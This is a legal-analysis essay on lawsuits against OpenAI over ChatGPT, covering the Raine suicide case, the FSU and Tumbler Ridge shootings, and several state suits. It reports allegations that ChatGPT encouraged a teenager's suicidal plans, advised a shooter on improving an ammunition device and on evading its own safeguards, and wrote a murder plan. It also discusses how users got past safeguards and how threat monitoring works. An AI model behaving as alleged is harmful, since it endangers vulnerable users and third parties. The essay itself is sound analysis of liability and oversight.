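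The Raines say that GPT-4o fails both tests. An ordinary parent wouldn't expect a homework assistant to encourage a child's suicidal plans, or its safety features to weaken as the child keeps using it. OpenAI could answer with *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), which limited the consumer-expectation test to products whose safety people can judge from everyday experience. How a language model behaves after hundreds of messages is a technical matter, but the family has a good argument for applying the test to the replies themselves, because jurors can judge without an engineer how a product sold to families should respond to a suicidal child.

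The risk-benefit test would focus on alternatives, such as ending a conversation after repeated signs of danger or passing it to a trained person. OpenAI could point out that millions of people discuss painful feelings with ChatGPT and that ending those conversations might leave some of them worse off. That is a real drawback, but the company would have to support it with evidence because it carries the burden of proof.

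### When misuse is a defence

In California, a user's breach of a product's rules doesn't by itself defeat a claim against the manufacturer. Under the state's standard jury instructions, a manufacturer that uses misuse as a defence must prove that the misuse was so extraordinary that nobody could reasonably have foreseen it, and that it should therefore count as the sole cause of the harm. If the misuse was foreseeable, the manufacturer had to account for it in the design.

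OpenAI will have great difficulty showing that Adam's use was unforeseeable. A company doesn't prohibit self-harm queries and attempts to bypass its protections unless it expects them. OpenAI had also built software to detect such messages, and teenagers are well known to use products without asking their parents. The company's best option would be to describe the misuse narrowly, as one person's particular way of disguising his purpose. But a broader description fits California's test better, since people often hide why they are asking about something they find shameful.

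The terms of use don't give OpenAI much more protection. California courts don't let a manufacturer use a contract to escape strict liability for a consumer's injuries, and the state generally lets minors cancel their contracts. The terms may still help OpenAI argue that Adam knowingly broke its rules, which could reduce the damages.

### Dividing the fault

Such a reduction is possible because of *Daly v. General Motors* (1978). Kirk Daly died when he was thrown from his Opel after a crash, and his family blamed the door latch. General Motors pointed to evidence that he had been drinking and wasn't wearing his seat belt. The California Supreme Court held that a victim's own fault can reduce damages in a strict liability case but doesn't bar the claim. Justice Stanley Mosk dissented, complaining that the decision brought negligence back into product liability. If a manufacturer is liable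 without any fault, it is hard to say what a jury should compare with the victim's fault, but the majority trusted juries to divide responsibility fairly.

Suppose a user gives a chatbot a false reason for asking a dangerous question and is then injured, and the loss comes to $10 million. All the figures here are invented.

| What the jury finds | Developer's share | Developer pays |
|---|---|---|
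| The chatbot would have answered a plain request too | 95% | $9.5 million |
| The safeguard was weak and the bypass was simple and well known | 70% | $7 million |
| The safeguard was better, but a defect remained and the bypass took long effort | 20% | $2 million |
| The bypass was unforeseeable and the sole cause | 0% | Nothing |

The bypass ends the developer's liability only in the last row. California lets users recover damages even when they are mostly at fault, so a user who was 90% at fault would still receive $1 million. The developer would also pay nothing if the jury found that the product had no defect and the company had taken reasonable care. A strong safeguard would help the developer most when the jury decides those two questions.

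A third person's fault can further reduce what the developer owes. Suppose $2 million of the loss is economic, such as lost earnings, and $8 million is for suffering or the loss of a relative's companionship. The jury finds the developer 60% at fault, the user 30% and a third person 10%. The developer may have to pay $1.4 million of the economic loss, which is everything except the user's share, but only $4.8 million of the rest, which is its own 60%, for a total of $6.2 million. Under the European directive, the third person's fault would not reduce the developer's liability.

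Juries have little experience deciding fault in chatbot cases. In *California Cases to Watch in 2026*, a lawyer named Yaghoubtil says that this type of litigation "has not been tested" and expresses particular interest in how juries will divide fault between companies and users. California law compares a teenager's conduct with that of a reasonably careful child of the same age, intelligence and experience, rather than an adult. Jurors may also be reluctant to put much blame on someone for the symptoms of an illness. In a wrongful death claim, OpenAI could argue that the parents were partly at fault too, but jurors might not welcome that argument from a company that gave parents no way to view their child's chats.

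### Suicide as a superseding cause

OpenAI could accept that the misuse was foreseeable and still argue that the suicide was a superseding cause, meaning an event that breaks the chain of causation. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeal court said that a negligent defendant is generally not liable for the suicide of a person who understood the act and could have controlled the impulse. The defendant is liable if its negligence caused a mental condition that made the impulse uncontrollable. Hospitals can be liable more easily because their job includes preventing patients from harming themselves.

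*Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988) also helps OpenAI. A young man killed himself after receiving counselling from his church's pastors, and his parents argued that the pastors should have referred him to a psychiatrist. The California Supreme Court held that counsellors who aren't therapists have no general duty to make such referrals, and worried that imposing one would discourage people from offering help. OpenAI can argue that a general-purpose chatbot is even less like a therapist than a pastor is.

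The Raines have two good replies. *Nally* was about failing to prevent a suicide, while they allege that ChatGPT actively contributed to one. And if a design was careless because vulnerable users might harm themselves, the fact that one did can hardly excuse the designer. The Raines must still prove that ChatGPT made a difference. Their own complaint quotes Adam as saying he had been suicidal since he was about 11, which supports OpenAI's point about earlier risk. But he said it to ChatGPT, so the system had that information while it continued the conversation.

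### Safeguards as evidence for both sides

OpenAI can present its referrals, training and terms as proof of care, but the family can use them to argue that the company foresaw the risk. The outcome is therefore likely to depend on how good the protection was.

The 377 flags are especially important because OpenAI's own software raised them all on one account. When the FTC withdrew its order against Rytr, it required reason to know that particular customers were breaking the law. A flag in a database isn't the same as an employee's knowledge, but a jury in a negligence case can consider what a careful company would have done in response.

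Acting on every signal would require a large staff. OpenAI later estimated that about 1.2 million people a week showed signs of suicidal planning or intent. If each case took a person ten minutes to review (an invented figure), reviewing them all would take 200,000 hours a week, or 5,000 full-time reviewers. OpenAI could reasonably argue that this was impractical in early 2025. That argument is weaker for measures that need fewer staff, such as reviewing only accounts with many high-confidence flags or automatically stopping certain conversations.

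How Adam got past the safeguards also matters. If he only had to give a false reason, the bypass is at least as much evidence of weak protection as of misuse. Krook's proposal would protect developers only against sophisticated jailbreaks, and a false reason would presumably not count as one. If Adam had to try many approaches over weeks, OpenAI has stronger evidence that it took care, but the argument that its systems had time to detect the attempts is also stronger.

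OpenAI's knowledge of the weakness is also in dispute. In its August 2025 post, the company wrote that it had "learned over time" about the failures in long conversations, but didn't say when. If its staff knew before April 2025, the family has a strong claim for failure to warn, but if they found out that summer, the family must show that proper testing would have revealed the weakness sooner. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) predicts that plaintiffs in these cases will ask for internal safety tests and red-teaming records, which could show when OpenAI knew.

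### Whether later improvements count

After the lawsuit began, OpenAI introduced parental controls, alerts and other protections. A jury might take these as proof that the earlier product was unsafe, but section 1151 of California's Evidence Code bars claimants from using later precautions to prove negligence, because lawmakers didn't want to discourage repairs. Claimants may still use them for other purposes, such as proving that a precaution was feasible if the company denies it.

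The rule is different for strict liability. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the California Supreme Court let a man injured in an off-road vehicle tell the jury that the manufacturer had later switched to a stronger metal for the gearbox. The court reasoned that a mass producer wouldn't leave a dangerous product unchanged just to avoid creating evidence, because that would lead to more injuries and claims. The Raines could therefore use OpenAI's later safeguards to support their design defect claims, but not as direct support for their negligence claims. One jury would probably hear both, so the judge would have to tell it to consider the evidence only for the design defect claims.

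Federal courts exclude such evidence in both kinds of claim, so the outcome could depend on where a family sues. The parts of the August 2025 post that describe a weakness rather than a repair are probably admissible in either system.

In their complaint, the family call the new parental controls cosmetic and note that a Washington Post reporter got around them within minutes. If they tell a jury that the new measures don't work, they can't easily argue that those measures would have saved Adam. But the alternative they mainly rely on is the refusal rule that OpenAI used before May 2024, so Section 1151 doesn't stop them from relying on it.

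### Section 230 and a chatbot's own words

Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, an online service can't be treated as the publisher of information "provided by another information content provider", so people generally can't sue a social network for a defamatory post by one of its users. Anyone even partly responsible for creating content counts as a provider of it under the law.

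That definition makes the defence difficult for OpenAI, since ChatGPT composes its replies. A reply that encourages a particular person in a particular conversation isn't something a third party posted, though the company could argue that the replies rearrange material other people wrote, or that users shape them through their prompts. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, have said they didn't mean it to protect the output of generative AI.

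Plaintiffs also try to avoid Section 230 by attacking the product's design. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* explains that they focus on human-like manners, memory and features that keep users engaged. This approach has partly worked against social media companies, whose case for immunity is stronger because users, not the companies, write the posts.

### Whether ChatGPT is a product

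*Barker* and *Daly* apply only if ChatGPT is a product. Courts have typically treated software as a service, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). If the San Francisco court does the same, the Raines would lose their strict liability claims. They would then have to prove carelessness, OpenAI would no longer bear the burden of justifying its design, and the later improvements would be harder to use as evidence.

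Earlier decisions differ on product liability. *Court's Ruling re Defendants' Motion to Strike* (2024) records that a Los Angeles judge dismissed the product liability claims in California's coordinated social media cases in October 2023 but let the negligence claims proceed. In *Argast vs Uber Technologies Inc* (2023), a San Diego County Superior Court judge accepted, for the purposes of an early motion, that the Uber app could be a product. Neither trial court's ruling binds other courts.

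The closest case about a chatbot is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which a mother brought in Florida after her son's death. In May 2025 the federal judge allowed claims of defective design and failure to warn to proceed, treating the app as a product where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas in its output. The ruling was preliminary, and Mondaq regards the question as open. The case settled before the court reached the merits.

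Losing this point wouldn't end the *Raine* case. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young users, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*. Families can therefore win on negligence alone, though they have more to prove.

### Where the San Francisco cases stand

On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy of the San Francisco County Superior Court coordinated 12 California cases against OpenAI, including the Raines', as *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, JCCP 5431 (*Order Re*, 2026). One judge will manage the evidence and common legal questions for all of them. OpenAI supported coordination, but it was opposed by the Raines and by First County Bank, whose suit concerns the killing of a user's mother.

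The order halted the cases until a coordination judge took over and barred further challenges to the complaints in the meantime. It didn't decide whether ChatGPT is a product, a question a defendant would usually raise in such a challenge. On 1 December 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco* still presented OpenAI's legal responsibility as undecided.

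Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents many of the plaintiffs, announced three more suits in October and expected them to join the group. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died by suicide. His family says that he had no history of mental illness and that ChatGPT, unprompted, led him into conversations that persuaded him life was suffering. If that is right, OpenAI can't rely on earlier illness or a bypassed safeguard, the two main arguments in its answer to the Raines. A single ruling on whether ChatGPT is a product could cover both families, but a jury would still need to divide the fault separately in each case.

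A federal court may reach its own conclusions. In April, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause a suit over the suicide of Stein-Erik Soelberg, whose killing of his mother is at issue in the First County Bank case. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that Seeborg had "substantial doubt" that the state cases would resolve everything in the federal one.

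### The complaints by eight states

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. The suits share lawyers and much of their text, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). Florida had filed a similar suit in June.

The states mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public, and parents in particular, that its products were safe when they weren't. They cite the 12+ and 13+ age ratings the company claimed for its app, its unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research, and warnings from whistleblowers. They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent. Iowa adds a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

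Some of the complaints allege that guardrails are easy to circumvent. In *Raine*, OpenAI uses circumvention as a defence because it shifts some of the blame to the user, but this defence is much less useful against a claim of deception. If a company tells parents that a product has effective protections and a child can get past them in minutes, the child's success is evidence that the statement was false. The states also don't have to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death, so they can avoid most of the argument about earlier illness and superseding causes.

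The states have to show what OpenAI promised and how far the product fell short. "Easy to circumvent" could mean that a 13-year-old only needs to enter a false birth date, or that a specialist can bypass the safeguards in an afternoon, and only the first would surprise most parents. OpenAI's August 2025 post also makes it harder for the states to claim that, after it was published, the company deceived anyone about long conversations. But the post doesn't help OpenAI defend assurances that parents had relied on before then.

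## Lawsuits over violent crimes planned with ChatGPT

In *Raine*, OpenAI can argue that the user was partly at fault for his own death. It can't make that argument about people shot by a ChatGPT user, because the victims had no part in the conversations and never agreed to OpenAI's terms. OpenAI must instead argue that somebody else committed the crime and that it had no duty to protect the victims. Lawsuits over two mass shootings, one in Florida in April 2025 and one in British Columbia in February 2026, are testing that defence. OpenAI says it could not have known what the Florida gunman planned, but its staff had reviewed and banned the British Columbia shooter's account about eight months before the attack.

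### The Florida State University shooting

In April 2025 a gunman killed two men and wounded six others at Florida State University in Tallahassee. Police arrested Phoenix Ikner, a student, who pleaded not guilty to murder. According to state authorities, ChatGPT had given the shooter information about weapons, when and where he would find the most people, and what draws media attention to an attack (Martin, 2026, *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*).

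Vandana Joshi, whose husband Tiru Chabba was one of the men killed in the Florida State University (FSU) shooting, sued OpenAI in federal court in May 2026. She argues that OpenAI should have built ChatGPT to alert someone when police might need to investigate a specific plan. A survivor, Reese Gourley, sued OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies in August, according to *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack* (Sutton, 2026).

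OpenAI told the Associated Press that ChatGPT had given factual answers that anyone could find in public sources, and had not encouraged anything illegal. This argument about marginal risk is stronger for single answers than for the whole exchange. Many students have an innocent reason to ask when the student union is busiest, but the question is more suspicious alongside others about ammunition and the news coverage of shootings. The pattern would be easier to spot if the questions came close together, with little ordinary conversation between them.

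Martin does not mention any flag on the account before the attack or any review by OpenAI's staff. The company has said it found the account after the shooting and gave the information to police.

In September 2026 OpenAI asked the court to dismiss Joshi's suit, arguing that it had no way of knowing about the plan and no legal duty to give a warning that might have stopped the attack (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). Joshi said in a statement when she sued that "OpenAI knew this would happen" because it had happened before.

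Joshi has also told the court that the First Amendment's protection of free speech doesn't cover OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. Her best precedent is probably *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), in which a federal appeals court let families sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers after a murderer had followed it. But the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of that ruling, that it intended to help criminals, and OpenAI has made no such concession. In *Garcia*, the Florida case against Character Technologies, the judge was not prepared at an early stage to treat a chatbot's output as speech, but that ruling doesn't bind the judge in Joshi's case.

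### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and younger brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself.

The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that OpenAI's automated systems had flagged Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025 because of conversations about gun violence. About a dozen employees discussed what to do, and some wanted to alert the Canadian police. Managers decided against it, and OpenAI banned the account. The company later said that its threshold for a referral was a credible and imminent plan to harm someone, and that it had not seen one. Van Rootselaar opened a second account and kept using ChatGPT.

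CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) summarises two Mother Jones magazine articles about the conversations. In one, unnamed sources say that ChatGPT praised an ammunition device the shooter had made and later advised her on improving it. According to the other, ChatGPT also advised her on getting around its safeguards. If that is true, OpenAI can hardly blame her for bypassing them. Global News' *ChatGPT allegedly wrote violent stories for Tumbler Ridge shooter* reports an allegation in court documents that ChatGPT wrote such stories for her.

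Survivors of the Tumbler Ridge shooting, bereaved families and the government of British Columbia are suing OpenAI in California. Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* reports 37 claims after one group joined. The plaintiffs say OpenAI was negligent because it did not report the shooter's ChatGPT conversations to police.

OpenAI filed dozens of motions in September to dismiss the suits, arguing that they belong in British Columbia. It said the shooting raises questions about the province's policing, mental-health treatment, firearms regulation and schools (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). Those questions bear on causation. Police had visited the home before over mental-health concerns, and had once seized and later returned firearms there. OpenAI could argue that one more report would have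 changed nothing. The claimants could answer that a report about gun violence might have led police to take the firearms away again, and that police would have had eight months to act on it.

The choice of court also affects how much plaintiffs can recover and what evidence they can use. Canadian law caps damages for pain and suffering at roughly C$470,000, adjusted for inflation, far below what an American jury might award. In British Columbia, an apology is not admissible as proof of fault. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to the town in spring 2026 that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted police.

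### When a crime breaks the chain of causation

Courts used to treat a deliberate crime as ending almost everyone else's responsibility. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965), an earlier edition of the American Law Institute's summary of case law, has a narrower rule. Under section 448, a crime is normally a superseding cause, meaning that it ends the liability of someone whose carelessness gave the criminal the opportunity, unless that person realised, or should have realised, that they might be creating such an opportunity and that someone might take it. Section 449 adds that a crime doesn't end liability if the likelihood of it is "one of the hazards which makes the actor negligent".

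Suppose a warehouse hires a guard to keep burglars out and the guard falls asleep. If burglars then empty the building, the guard can't call the burglary a superseding cause, because preventing it was the guard's job. The Raines can make the same argument about suicide, and it applies equally to safeguards against planned attacks.

Section 449 therefore helps the victims a great deal, but only after they have shown that OpenAI was negligent. They must also show that the negligence made a difference, and it may not have if the gunman already knew when the building was busy before he asked ChatGPT.

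A Canadian court might require more precise foresight. In *Rankin's Garage & Sales v. J.J.* (2018), a 16-year-old stole an unlocked car with its keys inside from a garage and crashed it, badly injuring his 15-year-old passenger. The Supreme Court of Canada accepted that the garage could have foreseen a theft but found too little evidence that it should have foreseen an injury from the thief's driving. OpenAI could argue that it foresaw people writing about shootings but not carrying them out. The analogy is imperfect because a safeguard against violent planning exists to prevent injuries, while people lock cars mainly to prevent theft.

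### When knowledge creates a duty to act

American law doesn't generally require anyone to protect a stranger from someone else's crime. The main exception for threats comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). Prosenjit Poddar, a student, told a psychologist at a university hospital that he intended to kill a young woman, whom the psychologist could readily identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. Campus police briefly detained Poddar but released him because he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and two months later he killed her.

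The California Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows, or by professional standards should know, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim, such as by warning the victim or telling the police. The duty rests on the special relationship between therapist and patient. The court answered the objection that therapy depends on confidentiality by saying that "the protective privilege ends where the public peril begins".

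OpenAI can argue that it isn't a therapist and doesn't have a therapist's relationship with its hundreds of millions of users. California courts have also declined to treat church counsellors as therapists. The claimants can reply that OpenAI had private notice of a danger and some control over the person who posed it, which is what mattered in *Tarasoff*. Its staff could read the user's conversations and end her access. This reply has some force, though closing an account gives a company far less control over someone's behaviour than a hospital has over a patient.

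Even if *Tarasoff* applies, its limits may defeat the claim. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a county released a young offender who had said he would kill a child in the neighbourhood, and he killed one within a day. The California Supreme Court found no duty to warn because he had not threatened an identifiable victim. If Van Rootselaar never mentioned her school or her family as targets, OpenAI will rely heavily on that case. Claimants face even more difficulty in Florida, where an appeal court refused to follow *Tarasoff* in 1991, partly because psychiatrists can't reliably predict violence.

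Claimants can avoid many of these limits by arguing that OpenAI helped to create the danger. A Los Angeles radio station offered prizes to listeners who reached a travelling disc jockey first, and two teenagers racing to find him forced another car off the road, killing its driver. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), the California Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the station without requiring any special relationship, because its contest had created the risk. Florida similarly imposes a duty of care on people whose activities create a foreseeable zone of risk to others. Joshi's claim fits this argument if ChatGPT's answers made the attack easier. The Tumbler Ridge claimants would need to rely on ChatGPT's answers to the shooter as well as on OpenAI's failure to alert the police.

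### General foresight and knowledge of one user

OpenAI could have foreseen that some people would discuss planned violence with a chatbot, because someone had already done so. Krook describes the English case of Jaswant Singh Chail, who told a companion chatbot on the app Replika in December 2021 that he was an assassin and meant to kill the Queen. The chatbot called his purpose "very wise" and told him he could do it. Police arrested him in royal grounds with a crossbow. At his sentencing in 2023, the judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason he had acted, but didn't consider whether Replika was liable.

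That kind of foresight supports duties in how a product is designed. Suppose a service has 500 million users and one in a million is planning serious violence (invented figures). The developer knows that about 500 users are planning violence, but not who they are. It can train the model to refuse to help them, look for signs of planning and decide in advance who will review the results. It can't warn a victim or call the police, because it doesn't know whom to warn or report.

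OpenAI's answer to Joshi is therefore strong against the claim that it should have warned someone about Ikner, but much weaker against the claim that it should have built a system that could detect him. To win the design claim, Joshi would have to show that a reasonable system would have identified this conversation without also reporting many harmless people.

The dispute in the Tumbler Ridge cases is over what OpenAI knew in June 2025. Its staff knew that one user was writing about gun violence in a way that alarmed some of them, but they didn't know that she would attack anyone. Some people who write about shootings are novelists, some are frightened, and some are angry but will calm down. OpenAI banned her, but that alone doesn't show it had enough evidence to call the police, since a company can reasonably ban someone on much weaker evidence.

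But once OpenAI had decided that she was too dangerous to keep as a customer, it should have expected her to try to return. Blocking a second account doesn't raise the problems of confidentiality and false accusation that a police report does, and the claimants don't need *Tarasoff* to argue that OpenAI carelessly gave her access again. OpenAI's best defence is that a determined person can sign up with new details that no reasonable check would connect to the old ones, but this would depend on which details she reused.

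### Whether monitoring creates liability

If knowing about a threat creates a duty to act, a company might face less legal risk by knowing less about its users. OpenAI's critics can cite its employees' alarm because the company had a system that flagged the account and people who reviewed the flags. The newspaper report of the employees' meeting would not have been possible at a developer that did no monitoring.

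American courts have faced this problem before. In 1991 a federal court held that CompuServe, an early online service, wasn't liable for a defamatory newsletter that it hadn't reviewed. Four years later a New York court treated Prodigy, a rival that did moderate its message boards, as the publisher of a user's defamatory post. Congress passed Section 230 in 1996 partly so that services wouldn't face greater liability for moderating content.

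A duty that depends on what companies know can also leave them free to decide how hard to look. American law requires online services to report child sexual abuse material when they learn of it, but not to search for it. In 2023, Facebook made about 17.8 million reports and Apple made 267, according to the national centre that receives them. Apple's services differ from Facebook's and offer less space for public sharing, but a gap that wide also reflects how hard each company looked.

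The argument is weaker in negligence cases, where courts also ask what the defendant should have known. Joshi is suing OpenAI over a conversation the company says it didn't know about, so ignorance evidently doesn't prevent a lawsuit. It may still help the company win, particularly in a state that limits the duty to warn to specific, known threats. Companies do have an incentive to avoid knowledge wherever liability requires actual knowledge of a particular person.

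Monitoring also prevents some crimes that would have led to lawsuits. Insurers and large customers may insist on monitoring too. These pressures are probably enough to keep a large developer monitoring, but they might not make it store detailed notes of what its reviewers thought.

Lawmakers could reduce the problem by protecting companies that monitor and report in good faith, while leaving them liable for ignoring their own criteria. California has a similar rule for therapists, who are liable only if a patient has made a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. They can meet their duty by making reasonable efforts to tell the victim and the police. Under such a rule, a company would benefit from having a good procedure and following it.

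### Privacy and the threshold for calling the police

In August 2025, two months after it banned Van Rootselaar, OpenAI published a post describing how it handled threats to others. Automated systems sent conversations containing such threats to a small team of reviewers, who could ban the account and might refer the case to police if they saw an imminent threat of serious physical harm. The company didn't refer self-harm cases to police, out of respect for users' privacy.

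The Tumbler Ridge attack exposed a weakness in requiring a threat to be "imminent", since someone eight months away from an attack may already be dangerous. In late February 2026 OpenAI told the Canadian government that it had made its criteria more flexible, so that it could refer a user who hadn't stated a target, a method and a time. It said it had also brought in specialists in mental health and behaviour to help with difficult cases, and it promised a direct contact for the Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. The company said the new criteria would have led it to report the account it banned in June 2025.

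That statement is damaging, but the Tumbler Ridge suits are in federal court, where claimants can't use a later precaution to prove that the earlier practice was negligent.

A lower threshold exposes more innocent people to the police. Suppose, using invented figures, that 500 of the 500 million users in the earlier example are planning violence. A detector flags 450 of them and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of everyone else, or about 50,000 people. Reviewers then decide which flagged users to report. Under a strict rule, they report 80% of the planners and 1% of the innocent users (about 500 people). Under a looser rule, they report 95% of the planners and 10% of the innocent users (about 5,000 people).

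| | Strict rule | Looser rule |
|---|---|---|
| People planning violence whom reviewers report | 360 | 428 |
| Other people whom reviewers report | 500 | 5,000 |
| Share of reports that are correct | 42% | 8% |

Under the looser rule, police visit 68 more dangerous people and 4,500 more harmless ones. The extra visits carry risks, though many would say that 68 possible attacks justify them. An armed officer at the door can be dangerous, especially for someone in a mental-health crisis, and police who find that 92 of every 100 reports are wrong may stop treating them as urgent.

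Fear of being reported may also stop people from confiding in a chatbot that could have calmed them down or suggested help. There is some evidence of this from therapy. *Doing Their Duty* (2014), by the economist Griffin Edwards, compared American states and found that laws requiring therapists to warn potential victims were associated with about 5% more homicides, perhaps because patients said less or therapists avoided the subject. States differ in many other ways, so one study isn't conclusive. People may also be more or less guarded with a chatbot than with a therapist.

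Privacy law is a bigger obstacle to early reports than to urgent ones. The Stored Communications Act, which restricts disclosure of users' electronic messages, has an exception for emergencies involving a danger of death or serious injury. If the act covers ChatGPT, OpenAI could use that exception to report an attack planned for tomorrow, but might struggle to use it for a user who has no target or date. OpenAI's new criteria are meant to cover that second kind of case.

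### Rulings and later suits

OpenAI relied on the Stored Communications Act, among other things, when it tried to keep the Tumbler Ridge conversations secret. On 3 December 2026, federal judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ruled against OpenAI, finding that it had not shown that the act applies to ChatGPT. CP24 reports that Corley also rejected the company's "vague reference" to British Columbia's privacy law, noting that nobody in the province had asserted a privacy interest and that the provincial government opposed secrecy. She ordered the release of the conversations on 8 December, apart from those about weapons and explosives.

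The ruling concerns public access and doesn't decide whether OpenAI owed the victims a duty. But Corley called ChatGPT's replies to someone who "identified herself as a minor struggling with mental health issues" a central issue, which suggests that the cases will concern those replies as well as the decision not to call the police. By 5 December, neither her court nor the one in Florida had announced a decision on OpenAI's motions to dismiss.

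Florida's attorney general opened a criminal investigation in April 2026 into whether ChatGPT had advised Ikner, and on 1 June the state filed its own suit against OpenAI and Altman, alleging that they marketed ChatGPT aggressively while concealing serious risks (AP's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*). The ten counts include negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). In September a federal judge returned the suit to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*), a ruling that decided only where the case will be heard.

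Oregon sued OpenAI on 17 November under the state's consumer protection law, seeking at least $2.035 billion and stronger safeguards. It accuses the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe for children while knowing that it lacked adequate protections (OPB, *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens*, 2026). The state also alleges that poor age checks and parental controls contributed to the British Columbia shooting (EconoTimes, *Oregon Attorney General Files $2 Billion ChatGPT Safety Lawsuit*, 2026). Attorney General Dan Rayfield told OPB that no specific incident in Oregon had prompted the suit. The shooting therefore helps Oregon more as evidence of what OpenAI knew when it made its safety claims than as an injury for which the state can collect damages.

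Another suit, about a woman in North Carolina, alleges that ChatGPT fed her delusions that her husband was abusive and then wrote a "personalized plan" for murdering him, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*. If the claimants prove this, OpenAI couldn't argue, as it mainly did in answer to Joshi, that the chatbot only repeated public facts. The husband would also be an identifiable victim, which *Thompson* requires, though the claimants would still have to show that OpenAI knew or should have known about the conversation.
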